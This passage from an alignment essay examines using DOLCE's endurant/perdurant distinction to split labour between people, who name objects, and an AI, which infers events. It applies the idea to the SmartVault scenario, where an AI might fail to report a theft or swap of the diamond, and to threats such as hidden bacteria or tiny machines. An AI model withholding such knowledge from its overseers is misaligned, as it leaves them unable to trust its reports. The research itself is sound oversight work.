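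The proposal uses a distinction from DOLCE, a general-purpose ontology developed for computer systems. Endurants, such as a diamond or a person, are wholly present at each moment, while perdurants, such as a theft or an illness, unfold over time. People would decide which endurants there are, and the AI would infer the perdurants that involve them. The first task goes to people because they are accountable and have a stake in the situation, not because machines can't pick out objects.

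This suits the SmartVault well. The owner specifies the diamond, the pedestal and the camera, and the AI works out whether a theft or a swap has taken place. It also suits the lumps of clay, because the asker decides what counts as one thing. But the bacteria and the tiny machines are endurants too. If only people could add endurants, the AI could report that Alice was falling ill or that people's choices were shifting towards paperclips, but it couldn't mention machines that hadn't done anything yet. In such cases, Christiano's suggestion would let the AI mention things the asker didn't know to ask about. For the meeting point to provide the same warning, people would have to let the AI propose new endurants and then decide whether to accept them, often without being able to check that they exist.
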